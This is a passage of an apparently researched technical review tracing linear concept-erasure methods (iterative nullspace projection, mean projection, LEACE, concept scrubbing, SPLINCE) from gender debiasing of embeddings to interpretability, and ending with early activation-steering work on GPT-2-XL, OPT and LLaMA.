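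Iterative nullspace projection removes many more directions than hard debiasing does, so its success might come only from the number removed. To check, the team compared ten rounds of their method with removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs, nearly the same pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. A linear classifier scored 54.4% after the learned projections and 80.7% after the hand-picked ones.

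A plausible reason for this large gap is that removing all ten differences removes gender only once, along with much that is peculiar to words like "Mary" and "gal". Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that one direction explained most of the variation among their pairs. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned directions, because the team trained them to predict the same labels that the test uses. And ten rounds equal ten directions only if the classifier has two classes, whereas the main experiment used three.

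The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how closely k-means clusters matched gender, and the score fell from 100%, a perfect match, to 0.31%. Three WEAT tests, on careers, mathematics and science, no longer showed a significant difference between male and female names. This last result deserves less weight because Ethayarajh and colleagues had shown that WEAT results can depend heavily on the choice of words. In a simplified version with one word per set, "door" was more male than "curtain" when they compared both with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they used "man" and "woman".

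The projections did least well on the neighbour test, where the correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The team's bound on distances suggests that the projections barely move words with the same lean relative to each other, in which case those words would mostly remain neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the remaining correlation need not always be a fault. "Chemist" may still count as male by this measure simply because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male. Bringing the correlation down to zero could mean moving "chemist" away from the rest of science.

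The method also edits every word, including words gendered by definition. After 35 rounds, the nearest neighbour of "Robert" had changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and the nearest neighbour of "Sophia" was "Hagia". Losing the similarity between men's names is a nuisance only in some applications. *OSCaR* (2020), a rival method that rotates gender and occupation apart instead of deleting either, argues more generally that projection can leave bias behind and still remove too much, for example by weakening the reasonable link between "pregnant" and "mother".

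The edited vectors did better on general tests of word similarity. On SimLex-999, which compares an embedding's similarity scores with human ratings, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. The team called the improvement surprising and guessed that gender had been distorting the scores. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tried 35 projections along random directions instead and got 0.447 on average, so most of the gain comes from removing dimensions of any kind.

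### From word vectors to hidden states

Prost and colleagues had shown in 2019 that hard debiasing could make an occupation classifier less fair. Ravfogel and colleagues ran their own method on the same biographies, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had collected from a public archive of web pages for *Bias in Bios* (2019).

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The 28 occupations range from professor, with 118,400 biographies, to rapper, with 1,406. Because the opening sentence gives away the occupation, the classifier sees only the rest. The measure of bias is the true-positive-rate gap, as in the study by Prost and colleagues. For an occupation y, it is the difference between the two genders' values of

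TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | gender = g, true occupation = y).

Such a gap can widen an existing imbalance if recruiters rely on the classifier. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them. A neural network could still predict gender correctly from the remaining text 68.2% of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The researchers compare the problem to orchestra auditions, where candidates play behind a curtain but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender.

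Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in the biographies and edited the vectors that represent whole biographies. They tried three kinds of vector: word counts, sums of word vectors, and hidden states from the last layer of BERT, a transformer model from Google. They then retrained the final linear layer to predict occupations from the edited vectors.

Even if gender is linearly guarded across the whole dataset, a linear classifier might still predict it within a single profession, such as nursing. The team therefore trained each round's gender classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. They used the 393,423 biographies that were still online. They summarised the gaps for the 28 professions by their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

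| Input | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT hidden states | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, the method roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by between five and six percentage points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470. With word vectors it fell to 0.425, while De-Arteaga and colleagues had got 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns.

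Later teams got quite different figures for BERT. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the method and found that the gap fell from 0.153 to 0.065 with no loss of accuracy. Iskander and colleagues found that it fell only from 0.156 to 0.135, and that a nonlinear probe could still predict gender from the edited hidden states with 95.8% accuracy. The method seems to reduce the gap reliably, but the size of the reduction evidently depends on the setup.

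One possible reason alignment researchers took up projection so late is that nobody had shown it to work on hidden states. By 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had shown this in a transformer with their biographies experiment, and their code was public, so this reason can explain the first four years of the delay but not the rest. However, they edited only the last hidden state, just before a small classifier. They did not change what a model wrote by editing its hidden states as it ran.

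A more artificial experiment shows the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The team predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, while varying how strongly sentiment correlated with the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English. When the two were unrelated, the method reduced the gap between the groups from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy barely changed. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Such a loss is hard to avoid, because dialect alone predicts sentiment 80% of the time in data like these, and the classifier can no longer use it.

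### What linear guarding does not guarantee

Ravfogel and colleagues describe several limits of the method and write that "the burden of verification remains on the user." The method needs enough training data from the same population as the data it will be used on, which they say is hard to achieve in practice. It does not protect an attribute against nonlinear classifiers. It also does not aim directly at any standard measure of fairness, although the true-positive-rate gap tended to shrink.

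They argued that if the input to a network's final linear layer is linearly guarded for gender, that layer cannot take gender into account. This later proved too strong. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), by Ravfogel and Goldberg from the original team and Cotterell, proved that the claim holds, under certain assumptions, when the final layer chooses between two classes, but can fail when there are more.

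Their counterexample uses four clusters of vectors, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the clusters at the upper right and lower left are male and the other two are female. The male and female averages coincide, and a linear model that estimates the probability of each gender can do no better than assign 50% to each. But a linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, which determines the gender.

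The example depends on the 2022 definition, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are. Under the 2020 definition, which counts correct guesses, these vectors would not be guarded, because a line that cuts off one cluster classifies three of the four clusters correctly. Under either definition, a guarantee about predicting gender directly does not automatically extend to a classifier with many classes. The biographies classifier had 28, and a language model's output layer has one for every item in its vocabulary. The proof shows that gender can leak in this way but does not establish how often it does.

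### One projection instead of 35

Ravfogel and colleagues note that their method resembles partial least squares, a statistical technique that Geladi and Kowalski explained in a 1986 tutorial. Both methods find directions related to an attribute one after another, but partial least squares keeps them as a compact summary of the data, whereas iterative nullspace projection removes them from the data. Partial least squares picks the direction with the greatest covariance with the attribute, while iterative nullspace projection uses the weights of whatever classifier the user trains.

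For an attribute with two values, the direction of greatest covariance is the difference between the two groups' averages, and it is a very good direction to remove. In the four-word example, the female words average (1, 0) and the male words (−1, 0), so the difference lies along (1, 0). Projecting it out once gives a better result than the two earlier rounds did. Each gender is left with one word at (0, 1) and one at (0, −1), so no classifier of any kind can tell the genders apart, and formality is intact.

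Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed this shortcut in 2022 and called it mean projection. They attribute the need for many rounds to the linear support vector machine, the type of classifier that the 2020 team had mostly used. It places its boundary according to the vectors nearest the other group and largely ignores the rest, so its weights can miss the direction in which the bulk of the two groups differ. The averages take every vector into account.

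On the 2020 word vectors, a single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words to 50.6%. Iterative nullspace projection took 14 rounds to get as low. After the single projection, the small neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy and the neighbour correlation was 0.745. After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection, the figures were 85.0% and 0.734. The single projection also disturbed the embedding much less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of a random set of words, compared with 43 after the 35 rounds.

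The full 35 rounds still gave better results on two of the three WEAT tests. But adding 34 random projections after the mean projection produced much the same scores on average. This is fairly convincing evidence that the later rounds were not picking up subtler traces of gender.

For the biographies, the team used one mean projection for each of the 28 professions, so the "single projection" in the paper's title does not quite apply. That was still far fewer than the 300 rounds used for BERT. Accuracy was 75.2%, against 74.7% for the iterative method, and the gap was slightly under 0.09, against 0.065. With word vectors, mean projection did slightly better on both measures. It also reduced the gap for word counts to 0.001, which is so different from the other results that somebody should check it.

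Mean projection may work badly when a few extreme vectors pull a group's average away from most of its members. Haghighatkhah and colleagues designed a variant that avoids this by using a kind of median, but it takes too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions. Groups with equal averages can also still leak information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups may have the same average on a linear score even though a member of one usually scores higher than a member of the other.

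The shortcut casts doubt on the 2020 paper's more general conclusion that an embedding's gender subspace is made up of "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. The number of rounds is a poor guide to how many directions a concept occupies. In the four-word example, gender is a single number, s, but the procedure needed two rounds because of the way the embedding mixed s with n. One round would have been enough if the embedding had stored them separately.

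Jin and colleagues prove that a reversible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can change the number of rounds the procedure takes. When they simulated a concept that depended on one direction, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with unmixed coordinates, but took at least two rounds in all 20 runs with each mixture they tried. The 2020 result is still good evidence that removing the "he" minus "she" direction is not enough, but it does not show that gender is spread over hundreds of directions.

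### Uses beyond fairness

Ravfogel and colleagues presented fairness as a case study for a general tool. They began their paper with examples unrelated to discrimination, such as a word representation that ignores tense, or a classifier that judges a text's formality regardless of its topic. At the end they suggested that the tool could help change a text's style, separate the kinds of information in a hidden state, and make networks easier to interpret.

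Iterative nullspace projection first caught on in interpretability research. Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect, but researchers can check by erasing that information and seeing whether the model's performance drops. Elazar, Ravfogel and others published this method in 2021 as amnesic probing, using iterative nullspace projection to erase the information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues list half a dozen further studies that had adopted it by the end of 2022, on topics such as negation, idioms and the passive voice. They recommend mean projection for this purpose because, if an eraser also removes unrelated information, a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the concept under study.

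None of these uses involved AI safety, but an "AI Alignment" grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the nonlinear method that Iskander and colleagues published in 2023. They tested it on gender in biographies and race in tweets, and also proposed using it for interpretability, privacy and adapting models to new subject areas.

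## LEACE, 2023: a shared paper between the two lines of work

### Erasing a property to see whether a model uses it

The inventors of iterative nullspace projection soon found a second use for it. Fairness researchers erase gender because a system should not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead erased properties such as part of speech to test whether a language model got worse at predicting words without them. Three of the four authors had worked on the original 2020 method, and the paper used its projections unchanged.

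The LEACE paper tested BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%. The researchers erased one property at a time from the last hidden state, just before the layer that chooses a word.

Almost any damage to a hidden state can lower accuracy, so they added two controls. One removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The other erases the property, then appends a vector that encodes its correct value and retrains the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

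| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
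| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The last two rows are the best argument for the method. A linear probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt BERT's word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish much.

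The top rows are harder to interpret. BERT's hidden state has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and poor predictions are unsurprising with so few left. Elazar and colleagues also ran a version that hid the target word from BERT. In that version, erasing grammatical role and removing random directions both gave 4.67% accuracy, because each had removed the whole hidden state.

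### How repeated projection damages other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the problem can start with the first projection. Iterative nullspace projection takes its directions from classifiers, and a classifier trained to predict gender will use any feature that helps, including profession. They prove that the classifier may use profession even when gender features alone would give perfect accuracy.

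Suppose, for example, that each vector holds a profession number followed by a gender number, with two women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and two men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of the gender number identifies everyone correctly. But a support vector machine is also trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest vectors. A boundary based on the gender number alone is at a distance of 1 from them. One based on the sum of the two numbers is equally accurate and is at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so training selects the sum.

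Projecting out that direction replaces the profession number with (profession − gender)/2. A hiring system that used only the profession number, and so ignored gender, would now depend on gender. Projecting out the difference between the women's average, (0, 2), and the men's, (0, −2), would have worked better here, because it would have removed only the gender number.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text with classifiers that were certain not to use the concept, because all their training examples shared one value of it. Erasing the concept should therefore have done no harm. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept. Whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data, repeated projection eventually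 reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy.

Stopping as soon as accuracy drops does not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the concept was sentence length, the classifier depended on length more at that point than it had at the start. Changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results cast doubt on amnesic probing. A researcher who saw the contradiction classifier collapse would wrongly conclude that it had relied on negation words. Removing random directions for comparison is a poor safeguard against this error, because random directions seldom align with the features that a task needs, while learned directions can. The theorem assumes neatly separated features and a classifier that maximises its margin, but the experiments do not. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every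 erasure method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways.

### A method without a classifier

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) dropped the classifier. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, computes the edit directly from averages and covariances.

Researchers from both lines of work wrote the LEACE paper. Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph and Stella Biderman were at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that trains open language models and studies their interpretability and alignment. Shauli Ravfogel was first author of the 2020 nullspace paper, so in this case nobody had to rediscover the method. Ryan Cotterell had worked with Ravfogel on the theory of guardedness and with Vargas on the 2016 debiasing method. The sixth author, Edward Raff, was at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

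*LEACE* also cites work from both sides, including the 2016 debiasing paper and the 2020 nullspace paper. To justify using a linear method on deep networks, it cites a 2021 study of transformer circuits by researchers at Anthropic and a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on the Othello model. Its stated purposes are still fairness and interpretability, and EleutherAI's notice of the paper gives the same two. Neither lists AI safety as a use, although safety researchers later applied LEACE in studies of knowledge that is present in a model but not reflected in its output.

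### Why equal averages are enough

The central theorem is that vectors are linearly guarded for a property exactly when every class has the same mean vector. If the property is gender, the average vector for women must equal the average vector for men.

The theorem depends on how predictions are scored. Belrose and colleagues use convex losses, for which the loss at an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Logistic loss, the usual loss for training probabilistic classifiers, is one example. Vectors are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. Counting wrong answers is not a convex loss, which is why the four clusters in the 2022 counterexample pass this test but fail the 2020 one.

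If every class has the same mean, μ, then any linear predictor b + Ax does no better than a constant one that always outputs b + Aμ. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction within each class is b + Aμ. The loss is convex, so the average loss within each class is at least as large as the loss at that average prediction.

For the converse, suppose that some class i has a mean μᵢ different from the overall mean μ. Under the logistic loss, the best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data, pᵢ. Its weights are all zero. If one now adjusts the weights for class i, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the average of (predicted probability minus true label) times x, which is

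pᵢμ − pᵢμᵢ = pᵢ(μ − μᵢ).

This is not zero, so a small step in the direction μᵢ − μ lowers the loss. The new predictor is linear and has a lower loss than every constant predictor, so the vectors were not linearly guarded.

The theorem shows that an eraser that multiplies each vector by a matrix P and adds a constant works if and only if P sends every difference between class means to zero. With k classes, the means differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, so erasing a two-valued property requires removing only one direction. The theorem also implies that the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues linearly guards a two-valued property, which they had not shown. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to compute the means, but only approximately for new data.

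### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many matrices pass this test. LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Let μ be the mean of all vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

and it works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W, the inverse square root of Σ. This whitens the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two numbers are correlated.
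2. Apply Q, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the differences between the whitened class means.
3. Multiply by W⁺ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original vector.

In a two-dimensional example, the vectors (x₁, x₂) have mean zero, x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The means of the two classes differ by (1, 1). To two decimal places, whitening turns this difference into (0.34, 0.94), which has length 1, and turns the vector (3, 1) into (1.43, 0.54). The part of the whitened vector along the whitened difference has length 1, and removing it leaves (1.08, −0.40). Undoing the whitening gives (2, 0). LEACE maps every vector (x₁, x₂) in this example to (x₁ − x₂, 0).

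No linear eraser does better, which can be checked by hand. The means differ equally in both numbers, so x₁ − x₂ is the only weighted sum, up to scale, with the same average in both classes. A linear eraser can therefore keep only this difference, and the best it can do is estimate x₁ and x₂ from it. The difference has variance 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. Its covariance with x₁ is 4 − 1 = 3, so the best estimate of x₁ is 3/3 times the difference, which is the difference itself. Its covariance with x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the best estimate of x₂ is zero.

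LEACE changes each number by x₂, so the mean squared change is 2 × 1 = 2. The ordinary projection maps (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2). This changes each number by the average of x₁ and x₂, so the mean squared change is 2 × (4 + 1 + 2)/4 = 3.5.

LEACE can change the vectors less than an orthogonal projection does, because an orthogonal projection finds the nearest point only on one particular line or plane. Linear guardedness determines which direction must be removed but not where the vectors end up, so LEACE can move them to a different line or plane that requires less change. In the earlier four-word example, mean projection left the words at (0, 1) and (0, −1), a mean squared change of 2. LEACE would leave them at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because formality predicts part of the first number, and the mean squared change would fall to 1. An appendix to *LEACE* uses the same four points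 with the two numbers swapped.

### Parts of speech, with less damage

Belrose and colleagues then repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. They erased the tags from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left a classifier able to predict the tags better than by guessing.

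The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. Iterative nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible, because iterative nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and it is hard to say what else was lost with them.

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer published a fuller comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, which reran the original experiment on three of its six properties. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after random removal in brackets. The unedited model scored 94.1%.

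| Property | Iterative nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the older method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the experiment could not show that BERT used either of them. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost nothing and targeted removal clearly hurt performance. The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the original estimates of the effect were much too high. Erasing coarse parts of speech with LEACE lowers BERT's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in the 2020 paper.

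Dobrzeniecka and colleagues explain in a footnote why the comparison still seemed necessary. They found that since 2024, 125 papers had cited iterative nullspace projection without mentioning LEACE or mean projection, and 59 had done the same with *Amnesic Probing*. Some of those papers may have cited the older work only in passing, but the count suggests that a better method can spread slowly even among people who read the same literature, without a divide between fairness and alignment to slow it.

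### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a property from one layer may not keep it out of a model, because later layers can recompute it from the surrounding words. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. Iterative nullspace projection is too destructive for this, and they write that applying it to several layers would turn a transformer's output into gibberish.

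Concept scrubbing applies LEACE to a model's layers in order, because editing one layer changes what all later layers receive, and an eraser fitted to the original model may fail at those later layers. The method fits LEACE to the first layer, edits that layer's hidden states, feeds the edited states to the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer.

The team scrubbed part-of-speech information from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's own Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (pieces of words) and tested them on the same number of new tokens. The table shows the number of bits per byte of text for each model, where fewer means better prediction. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is an earlier method that removes information about the same labels with an orthogonal projection. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common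 each token is, not its context.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
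| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance. Both conclusions seem right for LLaMA but less certain for Pythia, where three of the four scrubbed models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that predictor, so even LEACE probably did other damage when applied at every layer.

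LEACE can make vectors longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the two-number example, it moves (1, −1), of length 1.41, to (2, 0), of length 2. Repeated across layers, this lengthening made the hidden states of some models grow until the computation failed. The appendix to *LEACE* describes a fix, which is to blend the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. Any such blend still guards the property, since both matrices send the differences between means to zero.

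The team wanted tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, including checks on whether a scrubbed model behaves as expected. If those went well, they suggested, developers could build scrubbing into training, though a network might then learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

### Nonlinear recovery

A nonlinear classifier can still detect an attribute when the averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested this on images of faces, using embeddings from four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. It measured the chance that a classifier scores a random face with the attribute higher than a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. After LEACE, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55 on new faces, while small neural networks reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

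Belrose and colleagues had expected something like this. They conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, they note, a vector could contain the property in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) has the more modest aim of making the classes' whole distributions similar, whereas LEACE equalises only their means. Because its training does not make the means exactly equal, one version applies a linear eraser first. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping more preserves more information but hides the property less well.

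### Leakage within a profession or a diagnosis

A different weakness appears even if every classifier is linear. On the biographies dataset, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last hidden state and kept the existing occupation classifier. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited hidden states, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

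Changing where the projection sends the vectors would not have prevented this. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions after a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation (the usual penalty on large weights). In the two-number example, LEACE and the orthogonal projection both keep only x₁ − x₂, so a new classifier has the same single number to work with in either case.

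Where the vectors land does matter if the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does with a large language model. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE, which they first called SPLICE, for this case. It prevents linear classifiers from recovering the unwanted property while keeping the covariance between the vectors and a task label unchanged. This can require a larger edit than LEACE makes. If the task classes in the two-number example differed only in x₂, SPLINCE would map (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − x₁), with a mean squared change of 8, compared with 2 for LEACE.

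They tested it on sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", after which a language model may continue with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a job's male stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and a one-point increase in its factual score multiplied them by 15.71. These figures became 0.85 and 12.14 with LEACE, and 0.79 and 24.27 with SPLINCE. A value of 1 would mean no influence, so both methods removed the stereotype and slightly overshot. SPLINCE strengthened the factual link rather than just preserving it. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, which researchers often want to edit.

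Neither method addresses the probable reason the gap reopened. The gap is between men and women in the same occupation, whereas LEACE guards gender across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that these two goals conflict whenever the task and the attribute are associated.

The proof is easiest to follow in the paper's medical example. The task is to detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Among images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung. Among images without one, 11% do. Suppose that a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Then it averages 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the others. More generally, if the score differs by D between the diagnoses and does not depend on the tube within either, the two groups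 differ by

(0.88 − 0.11) × D = 0.77D.

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Then either D is zero and the score no longer detects collapsed lungs, or images with and without a tube score differently within at least one diagnosis. So an eraser that achieves linear guardedness across the whole dataset and leaves the task possible creates or preserves some information about the attribute within the task classes.

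The experiment used 19,237 X-rays and embeddings from a medical vision model. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, so the embeddings would have passed a routine check. Yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still rank images with the same diagnosis by whether they showed a tube, scoring 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Much of that score came from nonlinear classifiers, but a linear attacker still reached 0.606. LEACE also lowered the score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the argument.

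The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. It restored the linear detector to 0.865 and left the attacker at 0.767, about the same as before. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they attacked, so that the guarantees held exactly, linear attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. However, the new method makes the tube linearly predictable across the whole dataset again, through the diagnosis. Some estimates are also uncertain, because each test set had only 34 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung.

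The same conflict could plausibly explain the biography results. Most nurses in the data are women, so women and men can have equal average "nurse" scores only if scores differ by sex among nurses, among everyone else, or both. Belrose and colleagues did not test this explanation. But the 2020 team had trained each gender classifier within a single occupation, and their gap stayed at about half its original size after retraining, though they lost more accuracy. SPLINCE cannot avoid the conflict either, because it guards the whole dataset and deliberately keeps the task signal.

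## Activation steering, 2023: a similar method with other stated ancestors

LEACE appeared in June 2023. In the same few months, researchers interested in AI safety began to change what language models write by adding vectors to the models' hidden states as they ran. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described one of the first such methods, which they called activation addition. It finds a direction by subtracting one example from its opposite, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted "he" from "she", but Turner and colleagues traced the idea to other sources.

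### Love minus hate

Activation addition starts from two prompts that differ in the property one wants to strengthen, such as "Love" and "Hate". It then takes four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's hidden states from the first's, and multiply the difference by a number c, which sets the strength.
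4. Run the model on the user's own prompt. At the chosen layer, add the scaled difference to the hidden states of the first few tokens, then let the run continue.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model whose hidden states are single numbers. At layer 6, the prompt "I love dogs" gives −10, 20, 35 and 5, where the first number is for a marker placed at the start of every text. The prompt "wedding" gives −10 for the marker and 36 for the word. With c = 1 and nothing to subtract, adding the second list to the first gives −20, 56, 35 and 5, and the model continues its computation from those numbers.

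They ran many of their experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model in which each hidden state has 1,600 numbers. Given the prompt "I hate you because" and the love-minus-hate vector, the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model as hostile as before. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is because a model's hidden states all share a large offset unrelated to love, which subtracting a second prompt happens to cancel. They instead subtracted the average hidden state over ordinary text, which works even when a property has no obvious opposite. On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, this raised a steered model's accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer.

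Activation addition needs no training, only a few runs of the model. But the user must find a good layer and a good value of c by trial and error, and a c of 100 turned the wedding example into near gibberish. The sample texts also make the method look somewhat better than it is, since Turner and colleagues say they chose the most striking of three attempts for each.

### Weddings, toxicity and film reviews

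The paper's running example is a vector for weddings, made by subtracting the hidden states for a space character from those for "weddings". Adding the vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

The team also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. The vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 times its usual value on sentences about weddings and barely changed it on other sentences (0.994 times). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 on wedding sentences and 1.132 on the others. This is good evidence that the vector does something other than insert an extra word, but it is not evidence that steering beats prompting, because nobody would write such a clumsy prompt.

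The October 2024 version of the paper adds two tests on Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3 models. In the first test, the models continued prompts that tend to draw offensive text, and software scored the results for toxicity. In the second, they continued film reviews with the opposite sentiment. PREADD-S, a rival method, adjusts the model's word probabilities rather than its hidden states.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Negative turned positive | Positive turned negative | Disfluency, negative to positive |
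|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 0.134 | 44.5% | 17.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 56.4% | 43.2% | 21.0 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 62.4% | 63.1% | 67.1 |
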